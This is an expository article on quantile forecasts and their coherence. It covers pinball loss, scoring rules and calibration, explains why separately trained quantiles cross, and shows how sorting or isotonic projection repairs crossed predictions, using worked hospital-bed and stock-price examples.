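# Enforcing logical coherence on the uncertainty estimates of AI systems

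## What coherence requires of an uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty estimate describes how far an outcome may fall from a prediction. Many machine-learning systems routinely produce such estimates. A model of hospital demand gives a range of bed counts along with its best estimate, and a language model that answers forecasting questions can attach a probability to each answer. People act on these numbers, often on the extreme ones. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that financial risk management depends on the tails of a predicted distribution rather than on its expected value.

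A learned model can also produce numbers that contradict each other. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's demand for beds at one hospital, giving a 75% chance that demand will be at most 130 beds and a 90% chance that it will be at most 118. These probabilities cannot both be right, because whenever 118 beds are enough, 130 are enough too. Together they imply a probability of minus 15% that demand will be between 119 and 130 beds.

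A manager who is willing to run short on one day in ten cannot tell from this forecast how many beds to prepare. She could prepare 118, the 90% figure, but by the other figure even 130 would fall short one day in four. She could prepare 130 to be safe, but nothing in the forecast supports reading 130 as the 90% figure. Or she could ignore the forecast. In each case, she replaces the model's estimate with her own guess where she wanted help. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, argue more generally that forecasts in the wrong order match no valid probability distribution, which makes them hard for decision makers to interpret or trust.

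### Quantiles and the losses that grade them

The distribution function of a numerical outcome $Y$ gives, for every threshold $y$, the probability that the outcome is at or below it: $F(y) = P(Y \le y)$. A quantile reads the same curve in the other direction. One fixes a probability $\tau$, the quantile level, and looks up the smallest value that the outcome stays at or below with at least that probability:

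$$q_\tau = \inf\{z : F(z) \ge \tau\}.$$

The "90% quantile" is the quantile at level 0.9. A model usually predicts for a particular input $x$ (this hospital, this Monday, last week's admissions), so its target is the quantile of the outcome's distribution given $x$. A central prediction interval is a pair of quantiles; the 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations in the United States from many teams, asked each team for a median and eleven such intervals, or 23 quantiles for every place and week (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*). That many quantiles can contradict one another in many ways.

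Models commonly learn a quantile by minimising the pinball loss, which goes back to work by Koenker and Bassett in 1978. For an outcome $y$ and a predicted quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, it is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

At level 0.9, a forecast 10 beds too low incurs a loss of 9, and a forecast 10 beds too high incurs a loss of 1. This asymmetry makes the expected loss smallest at the quantile. Raising $q$ by a small step lowers the loss by $\tau$ times the step when the outcome lies above $q$, which happens with probability $1-F(q)$, and raises it by $1-\tau$ times the step when the outcome lies below, which happens with probability $F(q)$. For a continuous outcome, the two effects balance where $\tau(1-F(q)) = (1-\tau)F(q)$, which simplifies to $F(q)=\tau$. The loss at one level does not depend on the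 forecasts at other levels, so it does not prevent the estimated quantiles from crossing.

Pinball loss is an example of a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty $S(P,y)$ to a forecast distribution $P$ once the outcome $y$ is known. We write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected penalty when outcomes follow $Q$. The rule is proper if $S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)$ for all $P$ and $Q$, so that a forecaster who believes $Q$ minimizes the expected penalty by reporting $Q$. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and credits McCarthy with the first clear statement of it in 1956.

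The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is $r$, her expected penalty is

$$r(1-p)^2+(1-r)p^2=(p-r)^2+r(1-r),$$

and the only way to minimise it is to report $p=r$. Propriety is easy to lose by accident. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is strictly proper. FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cut the score off at −10 to avoid infinite penalties, and Bracher and colleagues point out that the truncated version is no longer proper.

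For forecasts in the form of quantiles, epidemiologists mostly use the weighted interval score; *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater signals, describes it as the de facto standard. It starts from a single central interval $[l,u]$ that ought to miss the outcome with probability $\alpha$. The interval score is the width of that interval plus a penalty for missing:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\tfrac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0)+\tfrac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0).$$

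The weighted interval score combines $K$ of these with the absolute error of the median $m$, and it equals the average of twice the pinball loss over all $2K+1$ quantiles:

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\Big(\tfrac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\Big)=\frac{1}{2K+1}\sum_{j=1}^{2K+1}2\,\rho_{\tau_j}(y,q_{\tau_j}).$$

Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, point out that training a model on summed pinball loss also trains it on the weighted interval score. This equivalence holds even when the quantiles are out of order. If the upper quantile $u$ lies below the lower quantile $l$, the width term turns negative and the formula still returns an ordinary-looking number, so a good score doesn't prove that the forecast was logically possible.

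### Calibration and sharpness

A loss measures calibration and sharpness together. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probabilities and what then happens. Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distributions are, so narrower intervals are sharper. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration, and much of the later literature starts from this proposal.

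Calibration has a weak and a strong form, and most of the confusion about what a "90% quantile" means comes from mixing them up. A forecast $\hat q_\tau$ has marginal calibration, the weak form, at level $\tau$ if $P(Y\le \hat q_\tau(X))=\tau$, meaning that outcomes fall at or below it a fraction $\tau$ of the time, averaged over all cases. It has conditional calibration, the strong form, if the same holds at each input separately, so that $P(Y\le \hat q_\tau(x)\mid X=x)=\tau$ for every $x$. Coverage is the observed fraction of outcomes that fall at or below a quantile, or inside an interval. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, call the two forms "average" and "individual" calibration. Terminology also varies in other papers. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, use "marginal calibration" for a property of fixed thresholds,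 and "conditional" to mean given the forecast rather than given the input.

A forecaster can satisfy the weak form by working out the quantiles of bed demand over the whole year and issuing the same numbers every day. Her coverage is right on average, but her forecast is close to useless on a Monday in flu season. Chung and colleagues use this kind of forecast to explain why the assessment must also include sharpness.

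The manager wants the strong form, which no method can guarantee in general. Conformal prediction, a family of techniques that adjust a model's intervals using held-out data, provides marginal coverage without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that this is not enough for anyone who needs a prediction to be valid for a given individual, and that exact conditional guarantees are impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the result for inputs that vary continuously, where any method that gave such a guarantee for every possible distribution would have to output a trivial prediction set.

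A remedy that improves loss may also worsen coverage, or the reverse. Chung and colleagues prove that for any model with perfect average calibration on a finite dataset, there is another with lower pinball loss at every level and worse calibration. Bracher and colleagues compared real one-week-ahead influenza forecasts for the 2016/2017 season from two models, KCDE and SARIMA, whose intervals were about equally wide. KCDE's 80% intervals contained the outcome 100% of the time and SARIMA's 88%. SARIMA's coverage was therefore closer to the stated 80%, but KCDE had the better weighted interval score, 0.25 against 0.35.

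### Coherence

Everything so far compares a forecast with outcomes, but coherence can be checked without them. A set of reported quantiles or probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them. For events, *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines the reported numbers $p_1,\dots,p_n$ for events $E_1,\dots,E_n$ as coherent if some probability measure $P$ has $P(E_i)=p_i$ for every $i$. The coherent set contains all coherent reports. De Finetti's criterion, that no bettor can guarantee a profit by betting at the stated probabilities, gives the same set.

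For the outputs that models commonly produce, the definition turns into constraints that a few lines of code can check:

- Quantiles rise, or at least do not fall, as the level rises: $q_\tau\le q_{\tau'}$ whenever $\tau<\tau'$. A violation is a quantile crossing.
- A distribution function rises, or at least does not fall, as the threshold rises, and it stays between 0 and 1.
- The probabilities of an event and of its complement sum to one. More generally, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" sum to that of "rainy", if warm and cold are the only options.
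- A contained event is no likelier than the event that contains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) has the standard example of a failure, a person who believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number.
- The probability of "A or B" equals the probability of A plus that of B minus that of both together, so it never exceeds the sum of the two parts.

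Crossing violates the containment rule. "At most 118 beds" is contained in "at most 130 beds", but the forecast at the start gave the contained event the higher probability.

For quantiles, the ordering constraint is also sufficient. Given any ordered list $q_1\le\dots\le q_m$ at levels $\tau_1<\dots<\tau_m$, we can construct a distribution with exactly those quantiles by placing probability $\tau_1$ on $q_1$, $\tau_2-\tau_1$ on $q_2$, and so on up the list, with the remaining $1-\tau_m$ added to $q_m$. Checking neighbouring pairs is therefore enough to establish coherence. For event probabilities, pairwise checks can miss an incoherence. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to "warm", 60% to "rainy" and 20% to "warm and rainy". Any two of these numbers are consistent, but all three together imply a 110% chance of "warm or rainy".

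Coherence is a property of the report alone, so a platform can test it as soon as a forecast arrives, weeks before anyone can measure coverage. hubValidations, a software package that checks submissions to forecast hubs, tests whether quantile and distribution-function values are in the right order and, where the format calls for probabilities, whether they sum to one. Predico, a forecasting platform that takes 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles at quarter-hour steps, is less strict. It strongly recommends the right order and warns contributors that crossed quantiles will hurt their scores.

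### How coherence and accuracy come apart

A forecast can easily pass these checks and still be much less useful than one that fails them. A forecaster who is certain, every day, that the hospital will need exactly 10,000 beds is perfectly coherent, but she would badly mislead planners. All her quantiles equal 10,000, so none of them cross. She gives every event probability 0 or 1, complements sum to one, and containment holds. Bracher and colleagues note that when a forecast puts all its probability on one value, its weighted interval score is its absolute error, so she scores 9,880 on a day when the hospital needs 120 beds. The crossed forecast from the beginning, 130 at the 75% level and 118 at the 90% level, does far better on the same day. Its pinball losses are 2.5 and 1.8, for a total of 4.3, while hers total 3,458 at the same two levels.

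A forecaster can be coherent and have perfect marginal calibration, yet state the wrong distribution every day. Gneiting and Resin give an example in which the outcome follows a bell curve whose centre the forecaster knows. Each day she blends the correct curve with a copy shifted a fixed distance to the left or right, depending on a coin toss. Each forecast is a valid distribution, so its quantiles cannot cross. The leftward and rightward errors cancel over many days, so coverage is exactly right at every level.

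Conditional calibration, by contrast, implies coherence. Let $F_x$ be the true distribution function at input $x$, and suppose the forecast is conditionally calibrated at levels 0.75 and 0.9, so that $F_x(\hat q_{0.75}(x))=0.75$ and $F_x(\hat q_{0.9}(x))=0.9$. If the predicted 90% quantile were below the predicted 75% quantile, then $0.9\le 0.75$ would follow, because $F_x$ is nondecreasing. So quantile forecasts that are conditionally calibrated at every level cannot cross. The argument also gives a lower bound on the error when quantiles do cross. The true probability at or below the predicted 90% quantile is then no higher than that at or below the predicted 75% quantile, so the errors at the two levels add up to at least 15 percentage points. At least one of the two is therefore off by 7.5 points or more, but we can't tell which from the crossing alone.

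Marginal calibration gives no such protection. Suppose half of all days are quiet and half are busy. On quiet days, the model's 90% quantile covers demand 100% of the time and its 75% quantile covers it 55% of the time. On busy days, the figures are 80% and 95%. Averaged over the year, coverage is exactly 90% and 75%, so an auditor who checks only those averages would miss that the 75% quantile is above the 90% quantile on every busy day.

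## Why separately learned quantiles cross

Ordinary training allows quantiles to cross because it treats each level as a separate problem. For levels $\tau_1<\dots<\tau_K$ and prediction functions $f_1,\dots,f_K$, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, write the usual objective as a sum of expected pinball losses:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} E\big[\rho_{\tau_k}(Y, f_k(X))\big].$$

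If every function has its own parameters, minimising the sum is the same as minimising the $K$ losses separately, so training the 10% model has no effect on the 90% model. Many networks instead share their hidden layers and have one output per level. Sharing tends to make the outputs similar, but the objective still has no term that compares them. Shen and colleagues fitted an unconstrained deep network to simulated data at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and its curves crossed.

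Minimising pinball loss does impose order in one weak sense. Take two levels $\tau<\tau'$, and let $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ be the functions from the same model family that exactly minimise the two losses on the same $n$ training cases. For any forecast $q$, the two losses differ by a simple amount:

$$\rho_{\tau'}(y,q)-\rho_{\tau}(y,q)=(\tau'-\tau)(y-q).$$

Since $\hat f$ does at least as well as $\hat g$ at level $\tau$, and $\hat g$ does at least as well as $\hat f$ at level $\tau'$, adding the two inequalities and substituting this difference gives

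$$\sum_{i=1}^n \hat g(x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^n \hat f(x_i).$$

The higher quantile is at least as high as the lower one on average over the training inputs, but this does not by itself guarantee the same order at any single input. For straight lines, the average prediction equals the prediction at the average input, so two exactly fitted lines cannot be in the wrong order there. If they cross, they do so away from the average input.

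### Two lines that meet

Suppose a model's 10% line is $2+0.6x$ and its 90% line is $1+1.4x$. At $x=5$ they give 5 and 8, a reasonable 80% interval. The interval narrows as $x$ falls, and the lines meet where

$$2+0.6x=1+1.4x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=1.25.$$

Below that point the two quantiles are in the wrong order. At $x=1$ the 10% quantile is 2.6 and the 90% quantile is 2.4, and at $x=0$ they are 2 and 1.

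The lines can cross even when nothing has gone wrong in training. If the training inputs ran from 3 to 10, both lines could fit the data very well, and no loss computed on those data would reveal a crossing outside that range. Saleh and Saleh (2021), in *Solution to the Non-Monotonicity and Crossing Problems in Quantile Regression*, point out that regression lines always intersect unless they are parallel. They regard a model as acceptable if the intersection lies outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the observations. Parallel lines would avoid the problem, but they would force the model to predict the same spread at every input. For demand that varies more in busy weeks than in quiet ones, that is a worse error than a crossing at an input that never occurs.

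### Where the errors come from

True quantiles never cross, so estimated quantiles cross only when errors at one or both levels are large enough to close the gap between the true quantiles.

Sampling noise is the simplest source. A different sample of days would have given slightly different curves, and where two true quantiles are close together, a small shift can reverse them. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) derives a bound for a linear model with $p$ components:

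$$P(\text{crossing})\le p\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2p^2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $m>0$ is the smallest gap between the two true quantiles and $\nu^2$ limits the variance of the estimation error in each component. With two components and a gap of 1, the bound is about 9% at $\nu=0.2$ and below one in 100,000 at $\nu=0.1$. More data shrinks $\nu$, so crossings of this kind eventually disappear. Adding levels shrinks $m$. In a bell curve the 50% and 90% quantiles are 1.28 standard deviations apart, while the 50% and 51% quantiles are only 0.025 apart, so a model with a hundred levels needs far more precision to keep them in order.

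Quantile estimates are usually noisiest in the tails, where there are few observations. In large samples from a bell curve, the standard error of the 99% quantile is about three times that of the median. The breast-cancer dataset NKI70, for example, has 144 patients, and for 67% of them follow-up ended before the event of interest. Training on 65% of the patients leaves about 31 observed events, of which perhaps three bear directly on where the 90% quantile should go.

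*Bayesian Quantile Regression with Subset Selection* (2023) compared several regression methods, none of them neural networks, and found that quantile crossing in the standard methods increased with the number of predictors and with how much the outcome's spread varied across inputs.

The two lines above are an example of extrapolation. Each fitted curve continues beyond the data in its own way, with no observations to correct it. The problem is nearly as bad at the edge of the data, because observations lie on only one side. For example, the curves fitted to school-growth data in Chang (2025), *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, cross at high prior scores.

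Quantiles learned by neural networks can also cross because optimisation is incomplete. Linear quantile regression has a convex loss, so standard software can find its minimum. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, and practitioners usually stop training early to prevent overfitting. If each quantile level has its own network, the networks start from different random weights and stop at different points, so the quantiles are no longer guaranteed to be in order even on average. In *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attribute crossing in unconstrained networks to finite data and imperfect optimisation, but they don't measure how much each contributes.

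Saleh and Saleh suspect that the root cause is the kink in the pinball loss at zero, together with the linear programming used to minimise it. On a dataset of 11 points, standard quantile regression at 100 levels produced only about ten distinct lines, and the number of points below the line repeatedly fell as the level rose. A smoothed loss removed that irregularity. This is decent evidence that the kink aggravates the problem in tiny samples, but I don't think it is the root cause. Like the pinball loss, the smoothed loss changes by $(\tau'-\tau)(y-q)$ from level $\tau$ to level $\tau'$, so it too imposes order only on average, and it still left six irregularities on a dataset of 47 observations with five predictors.

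### When the best-fitting curves themselves cross

Unlike the other causes of crossing, a wrong functional form cannot be fixed with more data. Let the input $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the outcome be uniform between $-x^2$ and $x^2$. The true 10% and 90% quantiles are $-0.8x^2$ and $0.8x^2$, which are in order at every $x>0$. Suppose a modeller fits a straight line to each of these curves with unlimited data. The line with the lowest expected loss at the 90% level is approximately $-0.024+0.589x$, and by symmetry the best 10% line is $0.024-0.589x$. The lines cross at about $x=0.04$, and the interval is reversed below that point, which covers roughly 4% of inputs.

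Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, base their analysis on whether the quantiles would still cross with unlimited data. For a fixed input, the population curve is the predicted quantile as a function of its level, using the best coefficients the model could learn from unlimited data. In the "monotonically correct" case, this curve increases with the level, and only the estimate from a finite sample crosses. In the "monotonically incorrect" case, the population curve itself decreases at some levels because the model approximates the true quantiles badly, and the estimate has estimation error as well. The large-sample theory of repaired curves differs between the two cases.

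A "monotonically correct" model can still be wrong. For example, parallel lines fitted to data with growing spread never cross, but they are wrong almost everywhere. A crossing in one fitted model also does not show whether the model is monotonically correct, because crossings can occur in either case. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the crossing is larger than sampling error could explain.

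Chernozhukov and colleagues fitted separate straight lines for food spending against income at 19 quantile levels, from 5% to 95%, using the budgets of 235 working-class Belgian households. Ernst Engel had used these budgets in 1857 to argue that the share of income spent on food falls as income rises. The lines spread apart at high incomes but converge and cross at low ones. At an income of 452, the 5th percentile of the sample, predicted spending repeatedly rises and falls as the quantile level goes up, but at the median income of 884 it does not fall.

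To see whether noise could explain this, they resampled the households 500 times and drew 90% confidence bands around the fitted quantile curve and a sorted version of it. Even at the low income, the sorted curve's band lay inside the original's. The data were therefore compatible with an ordered population curve, and they concluded that sampling error was the likely cause. That comparison is partly circular, because they built the sorted band by assuming that the population curve was ordered. They also drew bands around smoothed versions of both curves. The band for the smoothed sorted curve does not need that assumption, and the two bands overlapped almost perfectly.

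I find the conclusion plausible, but the test is weak because the bands are wide with only 235 households, so it could miss a mild crossing in the population. A simulation in the same paper also supports the conclusion. It used 1,000 samples of 235 households, drawn from models that imitated Engel's data. The average error of the fitted curve at the low income was 6.79 when the straight line was the right form and 7.33 when the true curve had a bend that the line missed. At this sample size, noise seems to matter much more than a modest error in the form of the curve.

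### How often neural networks cross

Published crossing rates for neural networks range from almost zero to 100%, partly because papers count different things. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction*, counted the crossings of the same models in four ways. The models follow DeepQuantreg, a method for predicting survival times that trains a separate network for each quantile level, in this case 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

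| What counts as a crossing | Six patient datasets | 27 simulated settings |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with at least one adjacent pair reversed | 18.24% | 34.17% |
| A reversed pair, out of all adjacent pairs | 5.07% | 10.49% |
| A patient whose 25% quantile exceeds the 75% quantile | 0.45% | 6.12% |
| A patient whose 10% quantile exceeds the 90% quantile | 0.18% | 2.11% |

On the patient datasets, the strictest definition gives a crossing rate a hundred times as high as the loosest. Most of these crossings are between neighbouring quantiles, where the gap is small. Of the 150 sets of networks trained on patient data, 146 produced a crossing for at least one patient.

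Yu and colleagues report much higher rates. They trained ordinary feedforward networks to predict the next day's opening, high, low and closing prices of 12 stocks, at nine quantile levels for each price. A day counted as crossed if any adjacent pair of quantiles was reversed for any of the four prices. On average, 87.69% of days were crossed, ranging from 44.66% for PetroChina to 100% for six of the stocks.

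These networks need not be much worse than the survival models. Five levels have four adjacent pairs, while nine levels for four prices have 32. If each pair crossed independently 5.07% of the time, the chance of at least one crossing would be

$$1-(1-0.0507)^4\approx 19\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.0507)^{32}\approx 81\%.$$

The first figure is close to what Huang and colleagues measured, and the second is not far below the average for the stocks. This is only a rough check because real crossings aren't independent, but it suggests that much of the difference between 18% and 88% comes from how crossings are counted. Chang warns that with 100 levels, rates can exceed 80% of observations under the same any-pair rule. Ding and colleagues also counted any crossed pair when they found crossings in 87% of time steps after recalibrating each level separately.

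The crossing rate also depends on how it is defined. *Bayesian Quantile Regression with Subset Selection* reports a separate rate for each pair of neighbouring levels, and treats equal predictions as a failure. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) measures the share of predicted quantiles that sorting would move. If the top quantile of nine falls below the other eight, which are in order, only one of the eight adjacent pairs is reversed, but sorting moves all nine values.

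More data usually reduces crossing. Huang and colleagues found a reversed pair for 2.4% of patients in their largest dataset (8,873 patients) and 45.7% in NKI70 (144 patients). Sampling noise would produce that pattern. But in the worst simulated setting, 65.2% of subjects had a reversed pair, even though the sample of 1,500 was the largest in the simulation. Follow-up ended before the event for 75% of subjects in that setting, which leaves fewer observed survival times than the sample size suggests. Poor optimisation could also have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

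The quantiles of large pretrained forecasters crossed far less often on the same stocks, on between 0% and 3.14% of days in the tests by Yu and colleagues. A rate of zero can result from how a model produces its quantiles. Chronos, Moirai and Kronos generate many possible futures and read the quantiles off them, and quantiles of one set of numbers are always in order. Time-MoE adds past errors to a single prediction, which also keeps the quantiles in order. TimesFM 2.5, which outputs its uncertainty directly, had the highest rate. In *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) note that two other widely used forecasters, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and Chronos-Bolt, have nothing to prevent crossing, but the paper reports no crossing rates.

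### What a crossing breaks

Software that uses quantile forecasts commonly assumes that they are in order. Yu and colleagues give the example of an opening price with forecasts of 95, 105 and 100 at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. To turn quantiles into a density, one divides the probability between two levels by the difference between their values. Between the median and the 90% quantile, this gives $0.4/(100-105)=-0.08$. A negative density is meaningless, and a program that takes its logarithm, as likelihood calculations do, will fail.

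Crossing is harder to notice in intervals. At $x=1$ in the two-line example, the 80% interval has a lower bound of 2.6 and an upper bound of 2.4, so no outcome can fall inside it and its coverage is zero. Its width is $-0.2$, which lowers the model's average width and makes the forecasts look sharper than they are. In the worst simulated setting of Huang and colleagues, the 80% interval was inverted for 29.6% of subjects. If all subjects counted equally, coverage could not exceed 70.4%, even if every other interval contained its outcome. Huang and colleagues call the coverage figure for that setting hard to interpret, but they consider coverage sound on the patient datasets, where only 0.18% of these intervals were inverted.

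A crossed forecast also gives more than one probability that the share opens at 102 or below. If we join the three forecasts with straight lines, the curve passes 102 twice, at level 0.38 as it rises and at level 0.74 as it falls. A program that searches for the level will return whichever it finds first.

Random sampling can still work when quantiles cross. The standard method draws a level at random and returns the quantile at that level. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that this produces a valid distribution even from a crossed curve, because any set of numbers has ordered quantiles. But this distribution differs from the one the model reported. If the price curve stays flat beyond its two end levels, 64% of the draws are at or below 102, which matches neither answer above, and the 90% quantile of the draws is about 104 instead of the stated 100. A simulation that uses these draws will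 run without an error message, even though sampling has changed the forecast.

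## Repairing finished predictions by sorting or isotonic projection

The easiest way to fix crossing quantiles is post-hoc repair, which replaces the quantiles a finished model predicts for an input with an ordered list. It needs no retraining or further data. Two widely used methods are sorting, which puts the predicted values in increasing order and reassigns them to the quantile levels, and isotonic projection, which finds the ordered list closest to the original in squared distance. Both run on each new prediction, so they guarantee order at every input. Fakoor and colleagues contrast this with training constraints, which hold only at the inputs the modeller chose in advance.

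Suppose a model predicts that a small ward will need 10 beds at the 50% level, 16 at the 75% level and 13 at the 90% level. Sorting changes these values to 10, 13 and 16, while isotonic projection changes them to 10, 14.5 and 14.5. Both results are coherent, but they differ at the 75% and 90% levels.

### Sorting

Rearrangement, the general form of sorting, builds on the random sampling described above, which yields ordered quantiles even from a crossed curve. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2006), in *Improving Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement*, apply it to any estimate of a curve that ought to rise. For a predicted quantile curve $f(u)$, where $u$ is the level, it has three steps:

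1. Draw a level at random, with every level between 0 and 1 equally likely, and read off the value of the curve there. Repeat this many times.
2. Work out the distribution function of the values. At a threshold $y$, it equals the share of levels at which the curve is at or below $y$.
3. Invert that distribution function. The new quantile at level $\tau$ is the smallest threshold whose share reaches $\tau$.

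In one formula, the rearranged curve is

$$f^*(\tau)=\inf\Big\{y:\int_0^1 \mathbf 1\{f(u)\le y\}\,du\ \ge\ \tau\Big\}.$$

Raising the threshold can only add levels to the count, so the distribution function in step 2 never falls, and neither does its inverse. The procedure leaves a curve that already rises unchanged. A grid of equally spaced levels requires no random draws, because each grid value has equal weight and step 3 just sorts the values from smallest to largest. With $B$ random draws instead of a grid, the error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt B$.

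With only a few levels, sorting the list of predictions and rearranging the whole curve give slightly different answers. The earlier opening-price forecast of 95, 105 and 100 sorts to 95, 100 and 105, which puts the 90% quantile at 105. Sampling from the whole curve put it at about 104, because the draws also include values between the three predictions. Most models output predictions at a fixed list of levels, and their users sort those predictions. The guarantees below hold for sorting whether or not the levels are evenly spaced.

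Some forecasts must be ordered in two directions. On a growth chart, predicted height should rise with both the quantile level and the child's age. Chernozhukov and colleagues rearrange the predictions along one direction and then the other, which leaves the chart ordered in both. The result can depend on which direction comes first, so they suggest averaging the two versions, and prove that the error of the average is no larger than the average of the two errors.

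### Pooling adjacent violators

Isotonic projection solves a small optimisation problem. Given predictions $q_1,\dots,q_m$ in order of level, it looks for

$$\min_{u_1\le u_2\le\dots\le u_m}\ \sum_{i=1}^m (u_i-q_i)^2.$$

This problem always has exactly one solution, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds it in time proportional to the number of levels:

1. Start at the lowest level and treat each prediction as a pool of its own.
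2. Move up. When a pool's value is lower than that of the pool before it, merge the two and give every member the average of their original predictions.
3. Compare the merged pool with the one before it, and keep merging backwards until the order is right. Then continue upwards.

For 10, 16 and 13, the algorithm keeps 16 after 10, but 13 is below 16, so it replaces both with their average, 14.5. That is still above 10, so it stops. The backward comparison matters for a list such as 13, 15 and 9. Merging the last two gives 12, which is below 13, so all three merge at 12.33. The algorithm uses averages because the members of a pool must share one value, and the mean has the smallest total squared distance to their original values.

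Projection leaves ties, which can cause problems later. If the 75% and 90% quantiles are both 14.5, the forecast assigns a probability of at least 15% to a demand of exactly 14.5 beds, which is coherent but not what any forecaster would intend. Ties also break the density calculation that gave a negative result for the crossed price forecast. Projection turns that forecast into 95, 102.5 and 102.5, so the calculation divides by zero between the median and the 90% quantile. After sorting, the same calculation gives $0.4/(105-100)=0.08$.

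### Why the total loss cannot rise

The pinball losses of the ward forecast show what each repair does when demand turns out to be 15 or 20 beds.

| Forecast | 50% level, outcome 15 | 75% level, outcome 15 | 90% level, outcome 15 | Total, outcome 15 | Total, outcome 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10, 16, 13 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 4.55 | 14.3 |
| Sorted: 10, 13, 16 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 4.10 | 13.85 |
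| Projected: 10, 14.5, 14.5 | 2.5 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 3.325 | 14.075 |

Both repairs lower the total for both outcomes. Projection does better at 15 and sorting does better at 20, so neither dominates.

Fakoor and colleagues proved that neither repair can ever raise the total, whatever the predictions, the levels or the outcome. For sorting, it is enough to prove this for one swap, since a computer can sort any list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Their proof checks three positions of the outcome separately. A shorter version starts by rewriting the pinball loss as

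$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\tau(y-q)+\max(q-y,\,0).$$

Only the first term depends on the level. Suppose a model predicts $a$ at level $\tau$ and a smaller value $b$ at a higher level $\tau'$. Swapping them leaves the sum of the second terms unchanged, because the same two values are still there. The first terms fall by

$$\big[\tau(y-a)+\tau'(y-b)\big]-\big[\tau(y-b)+\tau'(y-a)\big]=(\tau'-\tau)(a-b),$$

which is positive. The outcome $y$ has cancelled. A swap therefore lowers the total loss by the same amount for every outcome, namely the distance between the levels times the size of the crossing. For the ward this is $0.15\times 3=0.45$, which matches the table at both outcomes. A forecaster can work out exactly what sorting will gain before the outcome is known.

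The same argument shows that pooling cannot raise the pinball loss. Replacing two crossed values with their average puts the forecast halfway between the crossed pair and the swapped pair. Because the pinball loss is convex, the loss at that point is no higher than the average of the two pairs' losses. The swapped pair has the lower loss, so this average is no higher than the crossed pair's loss. Larger pools form one merge at a time. Just before a merge, all the levels in the lower pool share one value and all the levels in the upper pool share a smaller one. No other order of those values has a higher loss. Averaging the forecasts over all possible orders gives the mean at every level, so by convexity the merge cannot raise the loss.

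The gain from pooling two crossed values is at least half the gain from swapping them, or 0.225 for the ward. If the outcome lands between the two values, the gain increases by the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. At 15 beds the nearer value is 16, so the gain is $0.225+1=1.225$. At 20 beds the gain is only 0.225. Projection therefore beats sorting on this ward when demand is between 13.225 and 15.775 beds, and loses to it otherwise.

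Which repair is better on average depends on how far apart the true quantiles are. Let $c$ be the size of the crossing and $g$ the true distance between the two quantiles, and suppose that outcomes are evenly spread over the stretch between the crossed values, with density $(\tau'-\tau)/g$. The variable part rises from zero at either end to $c/2$ in the middle, so its expected value is

$$\frac{\tau'-\tau}{g}\cdot\frac{c^2}{4}.$$

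Sorting's advantage in the fixed part is $(\tau'-\tau)\,c/2$. Projection therefore has the lower expected loss when $c>2g$, which on the ward means when the true quantiles are less than 1.5 beds apart. Averaging the two predictions removes noise if they are noisy estimates of nearly the same number, but loses information if they are good values attached to the wrong levels.

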